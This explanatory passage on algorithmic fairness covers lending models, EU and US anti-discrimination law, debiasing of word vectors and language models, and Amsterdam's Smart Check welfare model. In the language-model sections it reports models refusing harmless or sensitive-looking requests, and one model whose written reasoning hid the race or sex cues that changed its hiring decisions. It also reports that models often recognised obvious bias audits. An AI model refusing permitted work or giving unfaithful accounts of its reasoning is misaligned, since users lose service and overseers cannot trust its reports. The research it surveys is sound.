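In one simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score only of people whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Of the 30 people in A whom the lender approved at random, 6 repay and 24 default. Their scores fall by 105 points on average, so next year's model will rate them as worse risks and the gap between the groups will widen, even though the lender equalised its refusals this year.

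The same arithmetic shows when a fairness condition helps. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will approve only people with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. People with a chance between 67 and 80 per cent would gain from a loan on average, but the lender would lose money on them. A condition that makes the lender approve a few more people in A helps them, because the additional borrowers come from this band. A stronger condition also makes it lend to people below 67 per cent, who would lose on average. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness conditions do better when scores underestimate the disadvantaged group, because more of its members are then safer borrowers than their scores suggest.

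The model covers a single round of lending and measures only credit scores. It leaves out what borrowers do with the money, such as starting a business, and what the lender learns from customers it would otherwise have refused. Including these effects could change the conclusion in a particular case, but they don't justify assuming that approving more people from a group must benefit it.

### Searching for a fairer model of equal accuracy

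The lender may be able to avoid some of these sacrifices by looking for a different model. Several models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals, so some may refuse fewer good payers in A. Such models can matter under American discrimination law. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff shows that a practice falls more heavily on one group, and the defendant may answer that it serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the need equally well.

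Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models, because developers can easily train and compare many models while an outsider cannot. The argument is persuasive, since a refused applicant has neither the data nor the model. A developer can start by training the same model with different random seeds, leaving out inputs that add little accuracy but widen the gap between groups, and trying other labels.

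Deciding what counts as equally good is harder. Suppose the lender finds a model that treats B exactly as before, but in A refuses 37 future defaulters and 7 good payers instead of 40 and 10. The total number of mistakes stays at 28, and A's false positive rate falls from 20 to 14 per cent. But there are now three fewer wrongful refusals and three more defaults, and a default usually costs a lender much more than a missed customer. The lender can fairly say that the new model is less profitable, though equally accurate, so someone has to decide how much profit the lender should give up.

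Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) add in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model which looks fairer on the available records may not be fairer to new applicants, because a plaintiff who searches through thousands of models will find some that look fairer by chance. They conclude that no purely numerical definition is enough and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. They also show that the computational obstacles to a search are weaker than they seem, so a company cannot easily argue that searching is too hard.

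### Permission to use sensitive data in Europe

All of this requires the lender to know which group people belong to, at least for a sample.

| Method | Definition it serves | When it needs people's group |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Demographic parity | During training |
| Adversarial debiasing | Demographic parity or equalised odds | During training |
| Constrained optimisation | Demographic parity, equalised odds and others | During training |
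| Group-specific adjustments | Mainly equalised odds or equal opportunity | For every decision |

Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, explains why European developers often could not get this information. EU directives prohibit discrimination on six grounds, and the GDPR restricts the processing of data about four of them: disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. An organisation may ask for explicit consent, but in many situations the consent is invalid because people do not give it freely. Van Bekkum imagines an agency that uses students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' house to look for those who falsely claim to live away from home. To check whether these inputs act as proxies for ethnicity, the agency would need data on the students' ethnicity, which the GDPR in principle forbids it to collect.

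The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk. The change matters for companies like Breeze, a Dutch dating app. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held in 2023 that Breeze could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but van Bekkum notes that the original exception did not cover dating apps.

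Under Article 4a, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonyms.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
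4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

The strict necessity test may be the hardest to pass. Van Bekkum, writing about the same words in the earlier exception, expects that a provider will have to specify which bias it is looking for and find it in the least intrusive way, for instance by testing a sample instead of the full dataset. Yet neither the act nor its preamble defines bias, and the methods for preventing discrimination are still immature. Synthetic data can only partly replace real records, because a developer needs some real records to generate realistic artificial ones.

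The conditions suit some methods better than others. A lender can reweigh its data, train the model and then delete the ethnicity records. To use separate cut-offs for ethnic groups, it would have to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. Separate cut-offs would also treat individuals differently because of their ethnicity, which equality law allows only in narrow circumstances. Read literally, the fourth condition could stop a lender from giving the data to an independent auditor.

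For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a gives permission without imposing a duty. Providers of high-risk credit and hiring systems will have to examine their data for bias from December 2027. Until then, a lender that does not want to know how its model treats ethnic minorities can choose not to use the permission.

### American limits on treating groups differently

American lenders face a similar shortage of data. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but other consumer lenders generally may not ask about it, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids treating applicants differently because of race, so a lender may not set a lower cut-off for one race. In employment, federal law has expressly banned separate cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991. The adjustments that did best in Cruz and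 Hardt's comparison are therefore among the hardest to use lawfully.

Methods that use group membership only in development carry less legal risk. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) argues that considering race while designing a model does not automatically mean treating anyone differently because of race. A developer who drops a poor proxy, or picks the fairer of two equally accurate models, still applies one rule to every applicant. Courts have not settled how far this argument extends, and it is weaker for methods such as reweighing, which explicitly weights records differently by group.

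Until recently, disparate-impact law gave companies a strong reason to make such changes. After President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for the credit act, removed the standard from its regulation, effective 21 July 2026. The standard had been there since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, records that the bureau expects lower compliance costs but concedes that some consumers may face "reduced legal protections" or greater barriers to credit. The bureau had no data to estimate the savings.

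The rule also limits special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups that lenders have served badly. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* describes new prohibitions and restrictions on programmes that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programmes, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

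Other agencies have made similar changes, but the effect on people who want to sue depends on the statute.

| Area | What federal agencies did | Can people still sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | CFPB removed the standard in 2026 | Disputed, because the act does not mention effects and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it |
| Housing, including mortgages | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its regulations | Yes, under court precedent |
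| Employment | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance in 2025 | Yes, under the statute itself |
| Schools and hospitals with federal funding | The education and health departments dropped the standard in 2026 | No, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001 left enforcement to the government |

Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. In education and health care, federal agencies were the main enforcers, so their withdrawal leaves a larger gap in enforcement. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department rescinded its rule without public comment. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the health department's final rule, which concerns the same civil rights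 statute. A ban on intentional discrimination tends to miss programs like the one that overlooked sick Black patients, because they do not use race as an input. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

The education department's defence is that fear of enforcement had pushed schools into racial balancing. In lending, this is a reasonable worry about demographic parity, since a lender anxious about its refusal rates could equalise them across groups and accept the extra defaults. But it is a poor objection to searching for an equally accurate alternative, because the lender would give up only a disparity it does not need.

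The lender still cannot ignore the effects of its model. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with their own strict rules. In May, fair housing groups sued the CFPB over its rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed another suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If the plaintiffs win, regulators and applicants may again ask why a lender did not use a fairer model that it could have found, so a national lender has good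 reason to keep searching for fairer models and to record its search.

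## Debiasing language models

A lender can also give a language model an application, along with the applicant's letters and bank statements, and ask whether to approve it. If the answers are yes or no, the lender can compare error rates between groups as it would for any other model. The company that provides the language model cannot do this in advance, because its customers may use the model to assess loans, write references or write stories. Most of this text also has no correct outcome, so there is no way to count false positives in a set of reference letters, for example. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) noted early on that fairness definitions require a set of people and a task of classifying them, and a general representation of language has neither.

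Researchers test whether a model's answers change with the demographic group mentioned or implied in the prompt. In a swapped-name test, they submit the same application under different names and compare how often the model approves it. In an association test, they ask the model to pair names or groups with words such as "office" and "wedding". They also compare refusals, for instance whether a model will write a joke about men but not about women. None of these tests shows that the answers are good. A model that rejects every applicant passes a swapped-name test, which is an extreme case of levelling down, or making treatment equal by making it worse for some and better for no one.

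### Removing gender from word vectors

Before today's language models, many programs represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors can capture relationships. In vectors trained on Google News articles, the difference between "man" and "king" is about the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the difference between "man" and "computer programmer" was likewise similar to the difference between "woman" and "homemaker".

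To remove such associations, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found the direction g that best captures the difference within the pairs. The product w · g then measures how far a word's vector w leans towards one gender. For words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted this part and rescaled the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

Words such as "queen" kept their gender. The real vectors have 300 numbers each, but an invented example with three shows what the method does. The first number is the word's position along the gender direction, with positive values for female.

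| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Captain | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

After debiasing, no word leans towards either gender. But "receptionist" is still more similar to "nurse" (0.8) than to "captain" (0.6), as measured by the dot product of their word vectors.

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that word vectors can retain much of their gender bias after debiasing. When a program sorted the debiased vectors of the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender into two clusters, the clusters matched the original lean for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 words could predict the original lean of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy, down from 98 per cent. Accuracy was higher, at 97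 per cent, for a rival method that gathers gender information into a single number during training so that users can remove it.

A lender that deletes sex from its records but keeps proxies for it has the same problem. Gonen and Goldberg did not test any decisions, so their results show only that gender information remained. But they point out that a program trained on biased hiring records could use that information to favour men's résumés without using the gender direction.

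### Models that pass explicit tests

Providers now train language models to avoid openly prejudiced answers, and the training works on questions that are obviously about prejudice. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on questions that invited a stereotype but did not give enough information to answer. The model correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

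They then adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. A model has no comparable reaction time, so they asked it to write one of two group labels next to each word on a list. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the score. For school subjects it is

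bias = (share of the girls' subjects that are humanities) + (share of the boys' subjects that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to girls and seven to boys. Five of the girls' subjects were humanities and five of the boys' were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the test in medical settings and found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials.

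A biased association matters mainly if it affects decisions. Bai and colleagues therefore had models write short profiles of two people and assign them different roles. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The bias was weaker in these decisions than in the word lists. The task also differs from ordinary hiring, because the model invented both candidates and had to give them different jobs. The models refused about 20 per cent of the decision tasks but none of the word lists, so a low rate of prejudiced answers may partly result from models refusing questions that look sensitive.

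Psychologists disagree about what the human version of the test measures. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a growing view that people's scores reflect word pairings they have often encountered rather than hidden attitudes. This interpretation fits language models well because they learn from such pairings. Apsel and Jones also found that scores can change when a model reasons step by step before answering. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The average for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, although that comparison used two different models. Scores for Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama hardly changed. An association score therefore applies to a model in one mode of use, and a lender should test the decisions it wants the model to make.

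### Swapped names in hiring and lending

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapts a field experiment on American employers to test 14 language models. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. This gap is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 among the employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 percentage points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it cannot show exactly when the change happened, but it shows that old results about bias against Black applicants may not describe current models.

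The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that instructions not to discriminate nearly eliminated gaps between groups in a simple hiring test. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompt still contained the instructions. Removing the references to diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference. Models also favoured Black candidates when membership of a historically Black college's alumni network, rather than a name, indicated their race.

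The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Newer models have done better in at least one careful test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race or sex. When asked what a request was for, the models identified it as a check for bias 89 per cent of the time if the candidates were identical except for their names, but only 2 per cent of the time if the researchers had disguised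 the check by varying the candidates' quality.

This is good evidence against large gaps under simple prompts. The evidence is weaker for lending and triage, where the rankings could not rule out a small penalty, and each field had only 12 basic profiles. Because the prompts were minimal, the study also does not show whether adding company details, as Karvonen and Marks did, would bring the gaps back.

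In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences in a mortgage test. They submitted 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many minority residents to four small models. Each model received every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood with similar income. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but only 34.0 per cent of the same applications when they appeared to come from white ones. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions of an application from those New York neighbourhoods, it gave the reason "Other", which leaves an applicant nothing specific to dispute, for 51.3 per cent of the Hispanic versions and 7.7 per cent of the white ones.

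The size of these gaps may not carry over to real lending. The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. It omitted credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also used a format that most of the models were not trained on.

The direction of bias can also differ between outputs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models suggest salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The suggested salaries were between 1 and 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, but in some models the name, title and pronouns alone produced a gap.

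Llama-3.1-8B illustrates why a provider cannot certify a language model as fair in general. It had the strongest preference for Black names in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, but in the mortgage test it refused applications from minority neighbourhoods an average of 12 percentage points more often. The tests used different cues as well as different tasks, so the cause of the difference is unclear, but the favourable hiring result would not have helped a mortgage lender assess the model.

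### Prompts, preference training and internal editing

The easiest way for a deployer to try to debias a language model is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the effect is hard to predict. In the mortgage test, telling models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1 points. With a general instruction to be fair, the models gave "Other" as the reason significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20.

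Preference training changes the model's weights before release. People, or another model following written principles, compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This is probably the main reason current models reject openly racist statements. But a rater who reads one hiring decision at a time cannot notice a three-point gap across thousands of them. Training that corrects for one bias may also overshoot and create another. Gao and colleagues suggest that such overshooting explains the reversal they found, though they did not test this.

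Internal editing changes the model's activity while it runs. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activity in each layer for applications with typically white names and for those with typically Black names. The difference between the averages gave them a direction u, rescaled to length 1, and they did the same for sex. For each piece of text, they then replaced the activity v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

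where b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white names average 3 along this direction and Black names average 1, every application gets a 2. This resembles the method for word vectors, except that it does not set the value to zero. Zeroing had damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The edit kept every gap below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, even in the realistic settings. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, although the direction came from simpler examples. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a percentage point, and the worst-affected model lost 3.7 points.

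Gonen and Goldberg's result is a reason for caution, because traces of race or sex may survive outside the edited direction. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions, which matter more to applicants than these traces do, but only in the settings they tried. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that unedited models can make equal mortgage decisions while holding internal information about race that can still change those decisions.

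| Method | What it changes | Who can use it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The text the model receives | Any deployer | Realistic details can bring the gap back, and some instructions widen it |
| Preference training | The weights | Mainly the provider | Associations survive, and the correction can overshoot |
| Internal editing | Activity inside the model | Anyone with access to the model's internals | It covers only the groups researchers chose, and can reduce ability |

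A lender that rents a closed model over the internet can usually use only the first method, which is the least reliable, so it has a reason to choose a model it can run itself.

### Overcorrection

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users asked for German soldiers from 1943 and got pictures of Black and Asian soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The tool had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Variety is a reasonable default when a user asks for "a doctor" without specifying race, but the tuning also imposed it on the request for soldiers, where it was historically inaccurate.

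Language models can wrongly ignore differences between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) argues that researchers have encouraged this by treating every difference between groups as bias. Of 37 earlier fairness tests, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. But some differences matter. For example, an American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for an employee's hijab, though not for a baseball cap, and a synagogue may restrict some jobs to Jewish applicants.

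Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test for this. Half call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. One score is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

A second score penalises models for distinguishing between groups when they shouldn't, since a model could otherwise score well by always treating groups differently. Tests on ten models showed that existing debiasing methods can make models worse at recognising when groups should be treated differently (difference awareness). *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation: models may register the relevant difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Results on four sets of questions improved when models first identified relevant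 differences and then decided.

Models that favored Black and female candidates in some hiring tests overcorrected in a different way. They gave weight to group membership, rather than ignoring it, when applications were otherwise identical. Gao and colleagues reject such a preference in either direction, because a hiring tool should treat equal applicants equally.

### Whether debiasing imposes a political view

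In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites image tools that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy first and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into these models unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas to exclude. It applies only to government purchases, and a company can meet part of it by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt.

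Supporters have a serious case. A few companies shape answers that millions of people read, and voters did not choose the values behind those answers. In the Gemini pictures, a social aim overrode historical fact. In the hiring tests, some models favoured particular groups in a way that many people, whatever their politics, would call discrimination.

Opponents reply that an uncorrected model is not neutral either, because it repeats the associations in its training text. Somebody also has to choose the raters and tell them what a good answer is. They argue that the order is itself partial because it singles out one set of ideas as dogma, and that companies that want federal contracts may drop useful bias tests to avoid trouble.

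The two sides disagree less about some kinds of debiasing than about others. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. The race of German soldiers in 1943 is a descriptive question, so correcting the pictures should not offend either side. Both sides also profess the norm that identical applicants should get the same answer. But one of Wang and colleagues' tests covers whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into particular occupations, and it counts some answers as correct. Many Americans reject the policy behind those answers. Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute such values, and let users choose which tests to apply. Providers should be at least as open about the values they train into a model, since their customers cannot remove those values as easily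 as users can skip a test.

Developers have also begun to publish tests of political neutrality. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. The test checks, among other things, whether a model states opinions as its own, covers only one side or refuses without good reason. OpenAI found that its models stayed close to neutral on calmly worded questions but did worse on emotionally charged ones. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and scored models on whether their two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

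Each company chose its own test topics and used its own models as graders, although Anthropic released its test so that others could repeat it. Such tests can catch a model that writes a full essay for one party and only three sentences for the other. They are less suited to questions of fact. If one party's claim is false, a model that treats both parties' claims alike will do well on symmetry but badly on accuracy, and the order requires both.

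## A welfare-fraud model built to satisfy all three principles

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam tried to meet all three principles with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigators to examine. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias, consulted benefit recipients, and handed over its code and documents when journalists asked for them. It still abandoned the project after a short trial. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents the fullest account, a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

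### What the city built

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted its Smart Check model to replace the caseworkers' first screening, flag fewer people and find more applications with errors. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

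The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, so staff could see how much each input added to an applicant's score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

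The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, and the label was whether an application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that staff could interpret "worth investigating" differently, so the model could reproduce any prejudice in their judgments.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for the city to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that processing personal data in this way was disproportionate. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the developers responded by removing inputs that might discriminate, such as year of birth. The council could only advise, and the city continued the project.

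### Choosing how to share the errors

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
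| Blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

By three of these measures, the model was harder on people without Dutch citizenship. By the remaining one, the share of flags that were wrong, it was harder on Dutch citizens. The city chose to equalise the false positive share:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged / everyone in the group

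Its reason was that needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It rejected the share of wrong flags as a measure because it thought this mainly described the model's efficiency.

This is a reasonable choice, but it protects groups better than individuals. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch ones were worth investigating, so wrong flags in the non-Dutch group fell on a smaller proportion of blameless people. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7 per cent, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch one. An applicant who had filled in the form correctly could fairly say that the city had picked the wrong definition.

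By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

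The developers then reweighed the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, which made the false positive shares of those two groups almost equal. They did not try to correct any other gap. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighing widened the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Reweighing also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than others. The city missed this because it did not check for bias by whether applicants had children.

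Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole might leave it unfair to migrant women, and that correcting it for migrant women might leave it unfair to those in certain districts.

### The live trial

The trial ran from April to August 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26 per cent). The application form told people about the model and let them opt out, though nobody did. Staff completed a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an investigator. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the system, adds that a third employee made the final decision on benefits.

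The journalists found that bias had reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The cut-off may have been part of the problem, because more than half the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer flags, but Lighthouse Reports could not easily explain why the bias had changed direction.

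The city's account is more favourable. Çapkurt reports that the city's evaluation found the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process, and according to openresearch.amsterdam, false positives fell. The city called the results on bias inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, which left no comparison group.

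The city's caution about the bias figures is justified, because the trial was small. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women applied. A gap of 22 per cent would then mean about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The trial is therefore weak evidence both that the model was biased against women and that reweighing had worked, which the city needed to show before using the model on everyone.

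The project team asked for about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the trial in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### How the principles helped and hindered one another

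The readable model helped people argue about fairness. If its curves show that each extra address on file raises the score, an applicant can object that people in insecure housing often move for reasons unrelated to fraud. But the curves do not show how many innocent people the model flags in each group. The city needed outcome data to find that out, and even those data could not show whether a disparity was unjust.

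In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains why a fairness measure is not enough to meet the legal test. A rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim, helps to achieve it, has no less harmful alternative and does not cause harm out of proportion to what it achieves. Explainability is useful because an organisation has to show that the part of its model that causes the disparity is relevant and necessary. Weerts thinks this is difficult, if not impossible, for a complex model. The disputed figures on effectiveness also matter for fairness, because the city could hardly have justified any disadvantage Smart Check caused if it was no better than caseworkers at finding errors.

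Weerts also criticises debiasing methods for ignoring the cause of a disparity. Reweighing, for example, changes the figures in the same way whether the cause is sparse data or prejudiced labels. Weerts recommends finding and fixing the cause instead. None of the 14 data specialists Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used debiasing methods.

Debiasing can also make a decision harder to explain. If a city equalised error rates by flagging some blameless Dutch applicants at random, it could tell them they were chosen by lottery but could not give them a reason based on their own applications. Reweighing avoids this, because everyone with the same inputs still gets the same score. But it changes how much the inputs count, so to justify a score fully, the city has to mention the correction as well as the past investigations.

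A readable model also does not guarantee that anyone receives an explanation. The Netherlands' highest social security court requires authorities to be able to tell people why they were singled out for checks. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the data commission that approved the project, could not tell from the published documents whether Amsterdam told flagged applicants why the model had selected them. The city put much more visible effort into explaining the model to its own staff and outside experts.

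The data could not settle which definition of fairness to use, so someone had to be accountable for the choice. Several of the specialists Weerts interviewed said such judgments should not be left to them, and some felt their organisations left the judgments to them too often. In Amsterdam, officials chose the definition, and members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the trial was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city had never set a policy on what counted as bias or when profiling was justified. A council debate would have let residents know whom to hold responsible for the definition, though it would not have produced a correct one.

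### When explanations serve some groups worse

An organisation that explains every decision may still serve some people less well than others. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) cite evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities. They trace such differences to three causes: how well the data represent each group, how well the explanation method fits the model, and how easily people can act on what they learn.

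A readable model like Smart Check removes the second cause, because its explanation comes directly from its rule, but the other two remain. If the training data include few recent migrants, the curves may describe what an error looks like in other people's applications. An explanation that mentions several past addresses is of little use to someone the authorities have moved between shelters, and an applicant who knows little Dutch may not understand it at all. Popoola and Sheppard argue that every group should be equally able to understand and act on explanations, but they say no existing measure tests for this. A city would have to ask applicants from different groups what they understood and whether they could use it.

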